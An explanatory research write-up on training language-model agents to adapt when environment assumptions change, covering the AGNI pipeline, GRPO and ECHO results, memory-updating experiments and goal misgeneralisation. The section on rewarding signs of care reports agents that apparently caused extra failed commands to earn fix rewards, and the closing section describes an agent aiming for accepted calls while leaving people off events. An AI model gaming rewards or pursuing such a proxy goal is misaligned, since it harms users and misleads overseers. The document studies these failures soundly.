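Singh and colleagues tried to train models to adapt to changed environments. They used the AGNI pipeline to make training tasks in which an assumption from an earlier successful run no longer holds, then trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each training set contained 8,000 tasks. The ordinary set had only unchanged tasks. In the paired set, 4,000 tasks each appeared in an original and a changed version. The unpaired set combined those changed versions with 4,000 different unchanged tasks.

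The table shows the 8B model's success on 140 pairs of test tasks that were not in its training data. The last column divides the adaptation gap by success on the original tasks.

| Training | Original | Changed | Gap in points | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 80% |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 80% |
| ECHO, ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 62% |
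| GRPO, unpaired set | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 51% |
| GRPO, paired set | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 51% |
| GRPO, paired set, with labelled actions | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 41% |

Replacing half of the ordinary tasks with changed ones more than doubled success after a change and barely reduced success on the original tasks. The pattern was the same for the 14B model, whose success on changed tasks rose from 24.6% to 35.5% with the paired set.

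ECHO is a training method that also teaches the model to predict what the terminal will print. A model trained with ECHO on ordinary tasks alone did nearly as well on changed tasks as one trained with GRPO on the unpaired set. Learning to predict output may help a model detect when the output is different, but the experiment doesn't test this. Singh and colleagues report results for changed training tasks only with GRPO, so it is unclear whether combining those tasks with ECHO would improve results further.

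In the last row, the agent must label each command before running it, stating whether it is executing a known method, inspecting the environment, diagnosing a problem, revising its approach or verifying a result. Adding this requirement to the prompt of a model already trained on the paired set raised its success on changed tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%. A model trained with the labels from the start reached 37.9%.

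These gains may not extend to every kind of change. The same pipeline produced the training and test changes, so the models were tested on the types of change they had trained on. On TB-Lite, whose tasks come from a different source, training on the paired set raised the 8B model's success on changed tasks only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

### Why a better model can have a wider gap

Ordinary GRPO training improved the 8B model in both settings but widened its gap from 29.2 to 45.8 points. Let B be the success rate on the original tasks and λ the share of that success the agent loses after a change. Then

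$$\text{gap} = \lambda B$$

The training left λ at about 0.80, so the model still lost about four fifths of its success when an assumption failed. The gap grew in proportion to B, which rose from 36.3% to 56.9%, because the model could complete more tasks, not because it had become worse at handling changes.

With ECHO, the gap was also wider than before training, although λ fell to 0.62 and success on changed tasks nearly quadrupled. An operator who chose the model with the smallest gap would pick the untrained model (29.2 points) over the one trained on the paired set (30.4), even though the trained model succeeds four times as often as the untrained one after a change.

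When a model is deployed in a changed setting, its success rate in that setting matters most. The gap shows how misleading the original success rate would be, and λ helps show whether training improved adaptation or only general ability. After ordinary training, the 8B model looks much more capable on familiar tasks, so an operator could trust it more in the changed setting, where it still fails 89% of the time.

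### Rewarding signs of care

Singh and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent for behaving carefully, as well as for completing the task. One version rewarded it for recovering from a failed command and for checking its work. Agents verified their results after their last change in 87% of runs, up from 49%, but their success rate on changed tasks rose only from 37.9% to 38.0%.

Another version made the agents worse. A completed task earned 1 point. The agent could earn another 0.1 for each new fix, up to two, that it tried after a failed command and a step labelled as diagnosis or revision. It lost 0.05 if any command failed. A successful run could therefore gain 0.15 points by including a failure and two fixes. Agents trained this way diagnosed a problem or revised their approach soon after 88% of failures, up from 32%. But the share of commands that failed rose from 17% to 41%, and success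 on changed tasks fell to 25.1%.

The reward may have encouraged agents to cause failures they could then fix. A third version added rewards for verifying and finishing successful runs and reached 38.8% on changed tasks, less than one percentage point above training without such rewards. Counting how often an agent appears to diagnose or verify is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it completes the task.

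### Training a model to keep its information current

Other training methods also aim to teach a model to update in general, rather than teach it a particular new fact. *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models* (Guoxin Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces ToolEVO, which trains a model while its tools change. The model tries different sequences of tool calls and learns from the environment's feedback to revise how it uses the tools. Like AGNI's changed tasks, this method depends on feedback that reveals the change, so it would not by itself prepare a model for a service that silently ignores an old field.

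In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) trained a model to keep its notes current. The agent reads conversations one at a time and can keep only a short set of notes between them. It then answers a question about a fact that has changed, such as where the user lives. On 78 questions based on realistic conversations, GPT-5.4 answered 92% correctly when it could see the full conversations and 77% when it had only its notes. Often the notes no longer contained the current fact.

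Patel then trained Qwen2.5-3B on 2,000 invented conversations, rewarding it for giving the current value. In one, the user settles in Chicago and later mentions having moved to Atlanta. The model's average reward on these conversations rose from 0.66 to 0.97. On the 78 test questions, its correct answers rose from 7 (9.0%) to 13 (16.7%).

Patel describes this as closing the gap, which overstates the result. Six additional correct answers from a single training run could be due to chance, and the model still got five out of six questions wrong. All the test questions concern facts that changed, so any improvement could come from better note-taking in general rather than a better ability to replace old facts. The environment can subtract points for outdated answers, but this run didn't use that penalty.

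### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

A reused model can also keep its skill but apply it to the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. This can happen when the intended goal and something else always occurred together in training, so pursuing either one produced the same reward.

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it after training, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, often without collecting the coin. Placing the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made the agent miss it less often.

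This is closer to relying on a spurious feature than to following an outdated procedure, because reaching the end was never the goal, and the change only made that visible. The BabyAI training had a different effect, since that agent lost much of its ability to use the shopping website. The extra failed commands in AGNI's experiment also have a simpler explanation, because the agent was rewarded for fixing failures.

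The calendar service could produce a similar case. Suppose a developer trains an agent while the service reads participants from `attendees`, and rewards it whenever the service accepts a call. During training, every accepted call creates a correct event, so the agent may learn to aim for acceptance. After the field is renamed to `guests`, an accepted call no longer guarantees a correct event, and the agent can keep getting calls accepted while leaving people off every event.

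A tester can look for this by showing the agent the stored event with its empty list of participants. An agent that aims for a correct event should try to fix it, while one that aims only to get the event accepted has no reason to. But an agent may also leave the event unchanged because it overlooked the empty list, so the tester should ask it whether the event matches the request. If the agent recognises the mismatch when asked but repeatedly leaves the event unchanged otherwise, a misplaced goal becomes a more plausible explanation.
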